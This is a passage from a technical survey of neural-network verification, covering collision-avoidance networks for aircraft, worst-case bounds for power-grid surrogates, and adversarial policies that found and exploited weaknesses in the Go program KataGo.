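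Even a correct proof covers only the property it was given. Boniol and colleagues checked the same ten properties on the tables and found that four fail in at least two of the five tables. They conclude that properties proved for the networks can be false for the system the networks imitate, but their evidence is weaker than it looks. Two of these four properties concern scores, and their method stores only the final advisory, so they can't have tested exactly the same statements. Of the other two, Reluplex had given no answer on one and had proved the other for just one of the 45 networks. The property that exposed the real error does hold in the relevant table, which supports the view that the fault was in the network.

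Collision avoidance suits such proofs because its properties can easily be written as formulas about distances, angles and speeds. *Science of Safe AI* points out that verification often can't handle properties that depend on meaning. A rule such as "stop for pedestrians" would require a formula that determines which camera images contain a pedestrian.

### Following an encounter to its end

A wrong advisory does not necessarily cause a collision, because the system issues a new advisory every second and may correct the error. A series of individually reasonable advisories can also lead to a collision. Closed-loop verification therefore examines entire encounters, in which each advisory changes the aircraft's path and thus the network's next input.

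In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) made the task as easy as they could for the system by assuming that the sensors are perfect, the aircraft follows each advisory immediately, and the intruder flies straight at a constant speed. They defined a near-collision as the aircraft having no vertical separation and being less than 500 feet apart horizontally.

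The method starts from near-collisions and works backwards. It divides them into about 1.27 million groups by position, speed, heading, previous advisory and whether the aircraft are at the same altitude throughout. For each group, it calculates where the aircraft could have been one second earlier if the last advisory had been, for example, a weak left turn. It then runs the networks on that region and keeps only the parts where they advise a weak left turn. It repeats this step second by second. If no earlier states remain, the group is unreachable. If it reaches states where the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, as they are at the start of every encounter, it has found a path to a near-collision.

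A region contains infinitely many states, so Bak and Tran round each state to a grid before passing it to a network. They can then run the network on every grid cell without analysing the network's units, so the method works for any type of network. However, the method analyses the rounded system, so they replay each dangerous path without rounding. If the aircraft pass safely, they try again with a finer grid.

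The search usually found a near-collision in the original, unrounded system in less than a minute. In one case, a fast intruder approached a slow aircraft, which began to turn as soon as the intruder came into range but could not get away in time. In a more worrying case, the aircraft was already moving out of the path of an intruder behind it, and the system turned it back. In a third, the advisory switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the near-collision, just as the angle $\theta$ passed from −180 to 180 degrees. These two values describe the same direction but are at opposite ends of the network's input range, and Bak and Tran suspect this jump was the cause.

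These are failures of the whole system, and the study doesn't separate the networks' errors from weaknesses the table would share. The slow aircraft in the first case might have needed an alert from farther away than the table allows.

Random testing would have missed most of the dangerous encounters. Bak and Tran ran 150 million simulations with both aircraft at the same altitude and found a near-collision in about one in 88,000. When the aircraft also approached each other vertically, the rate fell to about one in 21 million. At that rate, a test with 1.5 million encounters, as in an earlier safety study, would have a 93 per cent chance of finding none. The fastest aircraft in any near-collision in the second set was flying at 343 feet per second, while the backward search found a case at 964 feet per second.

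For aircraft flying at 1,000 feet per second or more, the method proved the rounded system safe in 32 minutes, but this does not prove that the original system is safe at those speeds. The method also checks the distance between the aircraft only once a second, so two aircraft approaching head-on at 1,200 feet per second each could cross the whole 1,000-foot danger zone between checks. Bak and Tran describe how to extend the analysis to continuous time.

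Bak and Tran report that an earlier closed-loop method, which can allow for sensor errors and pilot delay, took 227 hours of processor time to prove smaller networks safe for a single pair of speeds. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 comparison of verification tools for air-to-air collision avoidance, which found none that could both handle large problems and always reach an answer.

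### Storing the network's mistakes

If the table is available, engineers can correct a network's errors as well as search for them. Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, study a design called a Safety Net. They run a trained network on every grid point in the table and store the correct advisory for each point it gets wrong. In flight, the system rounds the current state to the nearest grid point. It uses the stored advisory for that point if there is one, and the network's output otherwise. The combined system matches the table at every grid point, however inaccurate the network is. A more accurate network only reduces the number of stored advisories.

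The tests used two simplified open-source systems, HCAS for horizontal turns and VCAS for climbs and descents. Sizes are in mebibytes (MiB), each slightly more than a million bytes.

| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Number of networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Share of points the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
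| Size of the stored corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

The networks were trained and tested on the same data, which would normally be a mistake, because the data include every grid point and the aim is to memorise them. The networks made fewer errors when they learned only which advisory was best instead of all the scores. Christensen and colleagues suspect that the jump between −180 and 180 degrees causes some of the remaining errors in HCAS, and suggest replacing each angle with its sine and cosine, which don't jump.

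Christensen and colleagues describe the totals as reductions of almost three orders of magnitude for HCAS and slightly more than one for VCAS. They compare these totals with the 4,096 MiB that the full ACAS X would need, not with the much smaller tables of the two test systems. A plain table with one byte for the best advisory at each grid point would give exactly the same answers as the Safety Nets and take less memory, about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact format would shrink the VCAS Safety Net to about 20 MiB, which would be smaller than the plain table, but the HCAS networks alone are larger than the plain HCAS table. The experiment therefore shows that the correction works but not that the network saves much memory.

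It is also unclear how the sizes would grow for a full system. HCAS fixes the speed of both aircraft at 200 feet per second, while the real standard covers speeds up to 600 knots (about 1,000 feet per second). Christensen and colleagues estimate that each part of the full ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion states, roughly 20,000 times as many as each part of HCAS.

The guarantee applies only to the grid points. HCAS has 41 values for the intruder's direction, which are 9 degrees apart if evenly spaced, so the real direction can differ from the nearest value by up to 4.5 degrees. At a distance of 50,000 feet, the intruder could be about 3,900 feet to one side of the position the system uses. The Safety Net ensures that the advice is right for that rounded position, but it could be wrong for the real one.

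An earlier Safety Net, which Christensen and colleagues describe, avoided this problem by dividing the space between grid points into boxes. Verification tools, including Reluplex, checked whether the network's advice was consistent with the table throughout each box, and the system stored the table's entries for every box that failed. This method covers continuous regions, but the study examined only $\tau = 0$ and one speed for each aircraft, which still required 304,000 boxes.

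### Compressing the table without a network

Boniol and colleagues avoid approximation by using a binary decision diagram, which is a chart of yes-or-no questions that leads to an answer. Suppose the answer is yes if $y$ is true and at least one of $x$ and $z$ is true. A full tree that covers all three variables in every case has seven question points. A chart that starts with $y$ can stop when $y$ is false, and it needs only three. A decision diagram saves space by skipping questions that can't change the answer and by merging identical parts of the chart.

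To apply this to ACAS Xu, Boniol and colleagues write each state as 30 binary digits. They number the grid values so that neighbouring values differ in only one digit. Neighbouring states usually have the same advisory, so this numbering lets the diagram merge more of its parts. The order of the questions also affects the diagram's size. For one table, reordering them reduced the diagram from 902,180 question points to 483,638.

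The five diagrams are 1.8 to 2.8 megabytes each, while each table is 944 megabytes. Much of that difference comes from leaving out the scores, but a table with one byte per state would still need about 90 megabytes. The researchers compared the resulting program with every table entry and found no differences. On a desktop computer, the program took 0.45 microseconds on average, compared with 1.58 for a network. On small onboard computers, it was 25 to 70 times faster than a network.

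For this task, exact compression therefore provides nearly everything the networks were meant to offer, without their errors. It works because large regions of the table have the same advisory and because the inputs fit on a grid. Images with a million pixels can't be tabulated this way. Like a Safety Net, the diagram is exact only at the grid points.

When several intruders are nearby, ACAS Xu combines the scores for each of them, and when the sensors are uncertain, it averages the scores over several possible states. The decision diagrams leave out the scores, so they can't do either, and neither can a Safety Net whose network has learned only the best advisory. Boniol and colleagues estimate that storing the scores would take about 15 more binary digits, which would make the diagrams much larger.

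### What European guidance asks for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published guidance on machine learning in aircraft. Christensen and colleagues base their analysis on Issue 02, from 2024, and note that a proposed Issue 03 was still under consultation when they wrote. According to their summary, an applicant must give a numerical bound on the network's generalisation, meaning its performance on inputs outside its training data. The applicant must also verify both the trained network and the version installed on the aircraft against the network's requirements. Finally, the applicant must provide evidence that the network is stable and robust throughout its operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the system is specified and approved to work, including rare combinations of conditions.

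According to the guidance, statistical bounds on generalisation are usually too loose to be useful for large networks. Christensen and colleagues argue that a Safety Net solves this problem because its designers have checked every grid point, leaving no unseen inputs on the grid. The proposed Issue 03 splits the requirement into a bound derived in advance and one established afterwards, and Christensen and colleagues say the exhaustive check satisfies only the second.

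The Safety Nets paper's abstract says EASA requires 100 per cent correct outputs on the grid, while its main text describes Safety Nets as exceeding EASA's requirements. The objectives it lists fit the second description better, since they require bounds and verification, not zero errors. Those objectives also cover the whole operational design domain, and aircraft spend nearly all their time between grid points. An applicant with a Safety Net would therefore still have to show that rounding to the nearest grid point is safe, for example by checking whole encounters as Bak and Tran do.

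## Power grids: computing the worst case exactly

Engineers could check the ACAS Xu networks point by point because the lookup table was finite. Demand for electricity varies continuously, so a power grid has no such table. But for some grid calculations, a standard optimisation program can search the whole continuous domain and return the worst input. Researchers have used this method to compare the average, the sampled maximum and the true worst case for the same networks.

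### What a grid operator has to calculate

Optimal power flow is the problem of finding the cheapest generator settings that meet demand within the limits of every generator and line. Engineers describe a grid as a set of buses, the junctions where lines, generators and loads (the points of demand) meet.

Suppose a distant power station can produce 100 MW at $20 per megawatt-hour, but the line from it to a city carries only 80 MW. A generator inside the city produces power at $50 per megawatt-hour. If the city needs 60 MW, the distant station should supply all of it. If the city needs 150 MW, the distant station should supply 80 MW and the local generator 70 MW, at a cost of $5,100 an hour. The distant station has another 20 MW available, but the line can't carry it. The cheapest settings follow one straight line up to a demand of 80 MW and a different one after that. In a grid with hundreds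 of loads and lines, the relation between demand and the cheapest settings changes slope wherever a limit starts or stops restricting them.

Operators solve this problem to run the grid, clear electricity markets and plan new lines. Wind and solar power make supply harder to predict, so operators need to solve it for many possible situations. According to Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) in *Compact Optimality Verification for Optimization Proxies*, operators have to do this in real time to assess risk, and conventional solvers may be too slow on large grids. A neural network that imitates the solver can produce answers hundreds or thousands of times faster.

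The full problem, AC optimal power flow, uses the nonlinear equations of alternating current. Many operators use an approximation called DC optimal power flow, which assumes constant voltage magnitudes. Despite its name, it still describes an alternating-current grid. Its equations are all linear, which makes an exact worst case much easier to compute.

### Writing the network as yes-or-no choices

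In *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020) made the first full measurement of this kind, for networks that imitate the DC version. Each network receives the demand at every load and predicts the output of every generator except the one at the "slack bus". That generator supplies whatever is missing, so supply always equals demand, but it may have to exceed its limit.

The researchers mainly measured violations, or how far a prediction exceeds a limit. If a network assigns 430 MW to a generator that can produce at most 400 MW, the violation is 30 MW. To find the largest violation, they wrote each network as a mixed-integer linear program, a problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. This works because the only nonlinear parts of a ReLU network are its units, and each unit needs just one yes-or-no variable to describe it.

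Take a unit that receives $s = x - 80$, where the demand $x$ is between 60 and 100 MW, and outputs $z = \max(0, s)$. Its input lies between −20 and 20. With a variable $b$ that is either 0 or 1, four linear constraints describe the unit:

$$z \ge s, \qquad z \ge 0, \qquad z \le s + 20(1-b), \qquad z \le 20b$$

If $b = 1$, the first and third constraints force $z$ to equal $s$, and the second allows this only when $s$ is not negative. If $b = 0$, the second and fourth force $z$ to be zero, and the first allows this only when $s$ is not positive. The constraints therefore reproduce the unit exactly.

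Suppose the network assigns $30 + 0.9z$ megawatts to a generator with a limit of 45. With $b = 0$, the prediction is 30, which is within the limit. With $b = 1$, $z$ rises to 20 when demand reaches 100, and the prediction is 48. The calculation therefore gives both the worst violation, 3 MW, and the demand that causes it.

The networks in the study had 150 units, which allows $2^{150}$ combinations of yes and no, or about $10^{45}$. A solver avoids checking most of them by first letting each $b$ take fractional values. In the example, $b = 1/2$ would allow $z$ to be 10 at a demand of 80, where the real unit outputs zero. Because the relaxed problem allows such values in addition to the real ones, its maximum is a ceiling on the true violation. If the ceiling for a group of combinations is below a violation the solver has already found, it can discard the whole group. Otherwise, it fixes another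 $b$ and solves the relaxed problem for each of the two smaller groups. This procedure, called branch and bound, stops when no remaining group has a ceiling above the largest violation found. Reluplex, by contrast, tested whether a network could cross a threshold chosen in advance.

### Average, sampled maximum and worst case on seven grids

Venzke and colleagues used seven test grids with 9 to 300 buses. Most came from a public collection described in *The Power Grid Library for Benchmarking AC Optimal Power Flow Algorithms* (2019). They let each load vary independently between 60 and 100 per cent of its maximum, drew 100,000 random samples per grid and solved each one exactly. They trained five networks per grid on 80,000 samples and kept 20,000 for testing. The table gives the violation of generator limits in megawatts, averaged over the five networks. The sampled maximum is the largest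 violation in all 100,000 samples.

| Buses | Loads | Average over test samples | Sampled maximum | Worst case | Worst case ÷ sampled maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3 | 0.07 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 1.1 |
| 30 | 21 | 0.00 | 1.7 | 3.6 | 2.1 |
| 39 | 21 | 0.71 | 51.9 | 270.6 | 5.2 |
| 57 | 42 | 0.24 | 4.2 | 23.7 | 5.6 |
| 118 | 99 | 8.21 | 149.4 | 997.8 | 6.7 |
| 162 | 113 | 9.11 | 228.0 | 1,563.3 | 6.9 |
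| 300 | 199 | 15.33 | 474.5 | 3,658.5 | 7.7 |

On the 118-bus grid, the average violation was 8.2 MW, or 0.2 per cent of the grid's maximum demand, while the worst case was 998 MW, or 23.5 per cent. The largest violation among the 100,000 samples was 149 MW, so relying on the samples would have underestimated the worst case by a factor of 6.7. For line limits on the same grid, the average violation was 1.35 MW and the largest in the samples was 15.6 MW. The worst case was 511 MW, 33 times the largest sampled violation.

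The last column rises with the number of loads, as expected when a fixed number of samples must cover more inputs. With three loads, 100,000 samples are as dense as a regular grid with 46 values per load, but with 21 loads the equivalent grid has fewer than two values per load. The test power grids also differ in other ways, so sparse sampling may not be the whole explanation.

Part of the violation comes from the design of the surrogate. The slack generator absorbs the sum of all the other prediction errors, so if 18 generators are each set 10 MW too low, it must produce another 180 MW. It had the worst generator violation in 18 of the 35 networks, and in 24 of them the worst line violation was on a line connected to the slack bus. Spreading the shortfall over several generators might reduce the worst case without changing the network.

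The 57-bus grid did much better on line limits. The optimisation program showed that none of its five networks could overload a line anywhere in the domain. The samples had contained no overload either, but by the rule of three, 20,000 tests without an overload would only show that the overload rate was below about 0.015 per cent.

The same approach can measure the worst-case error, the largest distance between the network's settings and the best ones. Because the DC problem is linear, the conditions that define its best solution can be added to the program as constraints with more yes-or-no variables. On the 118-bus grid, the largest error in any generator's setting was 3.35 per cent of that generator's range on average, 35 per cent at most among the samples, and 266 per cent in the worst case. This calculation is harder than finding the worst violations, which took 1.4 minutes on average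 on a laptop, after 3.4 minutes of preparation. The program for the distance and a related one for excess cost took 25.6 minutes on the 118-bus grid, and three hours was not enough to get an exact answer for the 162-bus or 300-bus grid.

A shortcut weakens the claim that these worst cases are exact. To save time, the researchers fixed every unit that was always on or always off in the samples, which was 56.5 per cent of units on average. A unit that never switches in 100,000 samples could still switch elsewhere in the domain, and the paper describes no separate proof that the fixed units don't. A reported violation is easy to confirm by running the network on the input that the program returns. The 57-bus guarantee has no such input to test, so it depends more on the fixed units never switching anywhere in the domain.

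### How realistic the worst inputs are

The worst inputs lay at the edge of the domain, which includes combinations of loads that may never occur. Demand depends on the weather and the time of day, so it tends to rise and fall together in neighbouring districts. If the 998 MW violation requires full demand in half the districts and 60 per cent in the others, an operator could reasonably ignore it.

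Almost every sample is close to an edge of the domain for at least one load, though, because the chance that all 99 independent loads lie between 68 and 92 per cent of their maximum is about one in $10^{22}$. The samples lack cases with many loads near the same extreme. If the 99 loads were equally large, total demand in a sample would typically be within 1.2 percentage points of 80 per cent of its maximum, and nearly all of the 100,000 samples would fall between 75 and 85 per cent. A cold evening with every load at 95 per cent is realistic, but a network trained on such data would practically never have seen one. Treating the loads as independent therefore adds unrealistic cases to the domain and leaves realistic ones out of the training data. The published results don't separate these two effects, so it is unclear how much of the 998 MW an operator should worry about.

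Venzke and colleagues also tested the same networks for the 39-, 57- and 118-bus grids after cutting eight percentage points from each end of every load's range. All the worst cases fell below 20 per cent of their original values, and the worst generator violation on the 118-bus grid fell below 200 MW. They recommend training a network on a wider range of demand than it will face in use. This is difficult at the upper end because, above 100 per cent of maximum load, the problem often has no solution that respects all the limits, so there is no correct answer to train on.

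Chen and colleagues address the objection about independent loads with a domain in which one common factor scales the whole grid's demand and each load can deviate from that factor by up to 5 percentage points. They also use a different kind of surrogate, in which steps after the network keep every generator within its limits and make total supply equal demand. *Optimization Learning* (Van Hentenryck, 2025) presents such repair steps as a way to make surrogates trustworthy by design. We still need to know how much more the repaired solution can cost than the best one, including a penalty for overloaded lines.

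On the 300-bus grid, when the common factor could vary by 5 per cent either way, the worst excess cost was about $651,000, so the worst case was not negligible even with correlated loads. The solver took almost three hours to find it. When the factor could vary by 10 per cent, the solver had no exact answer after six hours, but it had found an excess cost of $597,000 and proved that the worst case could not exceed $3.8 million. The 10 per cent range includes the 5 per cent range, so its worst case must be between about $651,000 and $3.8 million.

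For a grid with 1,354 buses, the solver never reached an exact answer. With 20 per cent variation, the largest excess cost it found was about $579,000, while the ceiling was $236 million, roughly 400 times as high. The ceiling is a valid guarantee, but it gives an operator almost no idea of how badly the surrogate could perform.

### Bounding a network with straight lines

The AC version is harder still, because power depends on products of voltages and currents. An exact program has nonlinear constraints as well as yes-or-no variables, and becomes intractable for large grids. Researchers therefore use bound propagation, which computes a certified bound on the worst case much faster than the exact value could be found.

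The method replaces each unit with two straight lines. For the unit in the earlier example, whose input $s$ lies between −20 and 20,

$$\alpha s \;\le\; \max(0,s) \;\le\; \frac{s+20}{2}$$

for any slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Substituting such lines through the network, layer by layer, gives a straight-line ceiling and floor for the output in terms of the original inputs. The maximum of a straight-line function over a box is easy to find, because each input simply goes to whichever end of its range gives the larger value.

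Lines preserve some of the relationship between units. In the two-unit network from the previous section, $y = \rho(x) + \rho(-x)$ with $x$ between −1 and 1, adding the units' separate maximums gave a ceiling of 2. Adding their upper lines, $(1+x)/2$ and $(1-x)/2$, gives exactly 1, the true maximum. In most networks, though, the lines leave gaps that can build up from layer to layer. For example, at $s = 0$ the earlier upper line allows an output of 10 when the real output is zero.

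A program can tighten the bound in two main ways. It can adjust the slopes $\alpha$ to find the lowest upper bound, or it can split the domain into the cases where a unit is on and where it is off, as in branch and bound. The tool α,β-CROWN combines both and came first in the latest annual contest for verification software, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The contest includes AC optimal power flow, but only for perturbations around demand patterns with a known solution. Guaranteeing a surrogate's behaviour over its full range of demand is a much larger task.

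### Training against the worst case

Networks can also be trained specifically to reduce the worst case. In *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Minimising Worst-Case Violations in DC Optimal Power Flow*, Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis (2021) added a penalty for violations to the loss, both on solved examples and on 50,000 random inputs without known answers. On the 118-bus grid, the worst generator violation fell from 572 MW to between 177 and 246 MW, depending on the form of the penalty. The starting figure differs from 998 MW because these networks were smaller than those of Venzke and colleagues.

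The version with the lowest worst case, 177 MW, had an average violation of 3.23 MW, compared with 0.66 MW for the ordinary network. An engineer choosing on average violation would have picked the ordinary network, whose worst case was more than three times as large. Training with the full method also took almost three times as long.

That penalty still covers only sampled inputs. In *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025) added the certified bound itself to the loss. During training, bound propagation calculates an upper bound on the violation of each limit over the whole input domain, and the penalty is the average of these bounds. The bounds change smoothly enough with the weights for gradient descent to lower them. Training uses only the ordinary loss for the first 50 of 1,000 passes over the data, then adds penalties for voltages and line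 currents, and adds those for generators after pass 300.

The researchers tested two designs on grids with 57 to 793 buses. A "power network" predicts the generator settings, and a conventional solver then works out the voltages and flows. A "voltage network" predicts the voltage at every bus, and simple formulas then give everything else. After training, the researchers used α,β-CROWN to prove the lowest upper bound they could within 100 or 300 seconds. If time ran out, they kept the last bound proven, so the results are certified bounds and not exact worst cases.

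The table shows the voltage networks' violations of the limits on generators' active power, the power that does useful work. The values are in "per unit", where one unit is normally 100 MW in these test grids.

| Buses | Sampled maximum, ordinary training | Sampled maximum, with penalty | Certified bound, ordinary training | Certified bound, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 68.89 | 0.73 |
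| 118 | 1.21 | 1.48 | 70.98 | 2.32 |
| 300 | 3.80 | 3.70 | 171.85 | 17.20 |
| 793 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 3,820 | 4.66 |

The certified bounds fell by factors of 10 to 820, but the sampled maximums hardly changed and rose on three of the four grids. The bounds for ordinary training are implausibly high. On the 57-bus grid, the bound of 68.89 units is about 6,900 MW, more than five times the total demand. Giraud and colleagues attribute such high bounds to loose relaxations and the time limit.

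These results don't prove that the penalty reduced the true worst case. The true value is between 1.21 and 70.98 for the ordinary 118-bus network and between 1.48 and 2.32 for the penalised one, so the penalised network's worst case could even be higher. The training clearly did produce a network whose worst case can be bounded tightly. This is valuable because an operator who needs a guarantee can't use a network whose worst case is only proven to be no more than five times the grid's demand.

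Line limits gave the clearest success. On the 57-bus grid, the certified bound on line overloads fell from 10.96 to zero, which rules out overloads in the calculated flows for every demand in the domain. On the 793-bus grid, it fell from 38.33 to 2.12, and the bound on voltage violations fell from 53 times the normal voltage to 35 per cent of it. A violation that large would still be serious, and the researchers accept that the bound may need to fall further before widespread use. They point out that software can cut generator settings back to their limits, but an operator can't do the same with voltages and line flows, which follow from the physics.

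According to the paper's text, the bounds on generators' active power fell by at least 55 per cent for the power networks. But its results table shows drops of about 45 per cent on two grids, from 2.37 to 1.31 on the 57-bus grid and from 29.73 to 16.50 on the 300-bus grid. The 55 per cent figure matches the share that remained. On the other two grids, the bounds fell by 81 and 89 per cent. This design can certify only the generator settings, because the conventional solver calculates the rest by repeated approximation, which bound propagation can't handle. On the 300-bus grid, the largest line overload in the test samples, which no certificate covers, rose from 1.20 to 1.77 with the penalty.

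The objection about unrealistic loads applies here too. The training data had correlated loads, but the certified bounds cover every combination of loads between 60 and 100 per cent of nominal demand. When Giraud and colleagues narrowed this range, nearly all the power networks' bounds fell close to zero, and none kept more than 5 per cent of its original size. The voltage networks' bounds stayed large even for very small ranges, which the researchers again attributed to the relaxations.

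### What the guarantee costs

The penalty added little to training time for the power networks, but it increased training for the 793-bus voltage network from 19.9 to 28.3 hours. It doesn't slow the networks once they are trained. The voltage networks were 6,780 to 60,397 times as fast as a conventional solver, and the power networks, which still need a solver for the final step, were 40 to 140 times as fast.

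The penalty had a mixed effect on accuracy. The study scores a network's cost as a percentage, where 100 is a perfect match to the conventional solution. The voltage network's score fell from 97.8 to 95.8 per cent on the 300-bus grid but rose from 97.4 to 98.8 per cent on the 793-bus grid.

On the largest grid, the voltage network became worse at matching demand. Its predicted voltages imply a demand at each bus, which should equal the demand it received as input. At individual buses, the match fell from 89.5 to 84.9 per cent for active power and from 81.7 to 72.0 per cent for reactive power, which grids need to maintain voltage. Over the whole grid, the penalised network missed active demand by 1.3 per cent and reactive demand by 2.5 per cent, both above the 1 per cent limit that the researchers consider acceptable.

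This mismatch also limits the certificate, which covers only the line flows that follow from the predicted voltages. If the real demand at a bus differs from the demand those voltages imply, the grid will settle into a different state, with flows that the proof does not cover. Giraud and colleagues plan to extend the bounds to the solution of the power-flow equations, which would bring the certificate closer to the grid's actual behavior.

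## Searching for failures with an adversary

The exact calculations for power grids sometimes ran for hours without producing an answer, and many networks are even larger or make long sequences of decisions that no solver can represent. In these cases, engineers can use adversarial search, in which a second program looks for inputs that make the network fail. Like a sampled maximum, the worst failure it finds is only a lower bound on the worst case. If it finds none, the network may be sound, or the search may have been too weak.

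### How a search finds what random tests miss

Suppose a network fails only after ten particular choices in a row, with 20 options for each. A random test has about one chance in ten trillion of getting all ten right. If each right choice makes the network's output slightly worse, a searcher can find them one at a time, in at most 200 trials. But if the output doesn't change until all ten are right, the searcher has nothing to guide it and does no better than random testing. The isolated bumps in the sampling theorems give a searcher no guidance either.

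To find images that a classifier gets wrong, a searcher can follow the gradient, as in training, but adjust the image instead of the weights. Sequences of moves are harder to search, because each move changes what can come next. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) uses several programmed attackers to test a model that continues sequences of board-game moves. One attacker picks the legal move after which the model gives the highest probability to an illegal reply. Another picks the legal move to which the model gives the lowest probability, which leads the game into unfamiliar positions without aiming at a particular error. MADRID, a method in the thesis *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), searches for situations in which game-playing programs do badly, and needs neither gradients nor training. Training a searcher takes more computation, but the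 searcher can learn a plan that succeeds only after a hundred moves.

### Training an adversary against KataGo

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known trained searcher, built to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. KataGo learned by playing against itself. Its network gives a probability for each possible next move and estimates the chance of winning. Before each move, the program uses the network to explore possible continuations, and the number of "visits" measures how much it explores.

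The adversary played by the normal rules of Go. It could not see KataGo's weights, but it could run KataGo's network on any position. It started with random weights and learned only from games against frozen copies of KataGo. When planning ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, whereas an ordinary Go program assumes that its opponent plays as it does. Since a random player loses almost every game, the researchers first trained the adversary against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to a stronger one whenever its win rate passed a threshold. They then increased how much KataGo searched before each move.

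The adversary first learned to win by exploiting the scoring rules. KataGo would surround most of the board but leave a few of the adversary's stones inside. Under the computer rules KataGo was trained on, those stones stopped the area from counting as its territory. KataGo passed anyway, and when the adversary passed too, the game ended with the adversary ahead. The adversary won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo without search, after training for 20.4 days on one V100 graphics processor, 0.13 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo. When the researchers added a rule that kept KataGo from passing too early, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

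They repeated the search against the patched program. The new search took 2,223 processor-days, about 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo, and found a different weakness, which the unpatched program also had. The table gives the new adversary's results against the unpatched program.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
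| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans at 4,096 visits. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer. The win rate at ten million visits comes from only 50 games, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 58 to 84 per cent.

### The cyclic weakness

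A Go player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, the adversary builds a small group that KataGo surrounds, and then surrounds KataGo's ring from the outside. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but doesn't take them. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning typically stays above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often collapses only one move before the capture.

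The adversary beats KataGo but loses even to amateurs, so it must be exploiting a specific error in KataGo's play. A program that won by playing better Go would show only that KataGo could improve.

Other Go programs share KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but the adversary was still planning as if its opponent were KataGo. A Go expert on the research team studied its games and learned to use its method without a computer. He won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. Other players have since used the method against several leading programs.

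The trained search found two weaknesses in KataGo that, as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited before, even though Go enthusiasts and professionals had used the program since 2019. Simple attacks that the researchers wrote by hand did poorly against the patched program.

### Three defences

From December 2022, KataGo's developer started 0.08 per cent of its training games from positions with the cyclic pattern. The original adversary's win rate fell to zero in one set of 50 games. After another 1,155 processor-days of training, the adversary won 47 per cent of games against the improved KataGo at 4,096 visits.

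In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence with over twice as much training on such positions, and also tested two other defences. For the second, they alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. For the third, they changed the type of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods. Its developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local test of whether a group is safe that fails on large rings. The researchers therefore trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, which can compare distant parts of the board directly.

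They then trained new adversaries against each defended program. One result in the table, the 27 per cent at 65,536 visits, comes from the *Adversarial policies in Go* website.

| Defence | New attack | Defender's visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on cyclic positions, December 2023 version | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% |
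| Training on cyclic positions, May 2024 version | Larger cyclic group | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, small inner group | 65,536 | 42% |
| | Elongated cyclic group | 512 | 81% |
| | Elongated cyclic group | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, as if it could then take one back. A rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture, and a group of the adversary's stones that had seemed lost survives. KataGo's network receives the forbidden moves as an input, so the mistake isn't due to missing information. This adversary needed only 6 per cent as much computing as KataGo's training.

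The nine rounds show that a failed search for attacks is weak evidence of robustness. Three of the adversaries did relatively badly against the versions of KataGo they were trained to beat, so those versions looked robust. The final adversary, which trained for longer, beat all of those versions. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier adversaries had got stuck in training. Finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them.

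The transformer result makes it unlikely that convolution alone causes the weakness. Even the original adversary, which had never played against the transformer before, won 2.5 per cent of its games against it at 512 visits. But the transformer had only 563 processor-days of training, compared with over 15,000 for KataGo, and *Adversarial policies in Go* rates it just short of superhuman even at 32,768 visits. The researchers don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better. They suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never encounter the positions it misjudges.

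All three defences made attacks harder, and any fixed attack was easy to defend against, but none of the defences withstood a new search for attacks. Testing a repair only on known failures will therefore make it look better than it is.

### What Go can and can't show

Go seems like one of the easiest places to achieve robustness, so if robustness came automatically with skill, we would expect to see it there. KataGo plays far better than any human on average, so general weakness would not explain its rare failures. The rules determine who has won, so nobody can dispute whether an output was wrong, as they can with a blurred photograph. The opponent can only place a stone or pass. Self-play also trains the program against an opponent that is trying to win, and an idealised form of self-play provably leads to a strategy that nobody can exploit.

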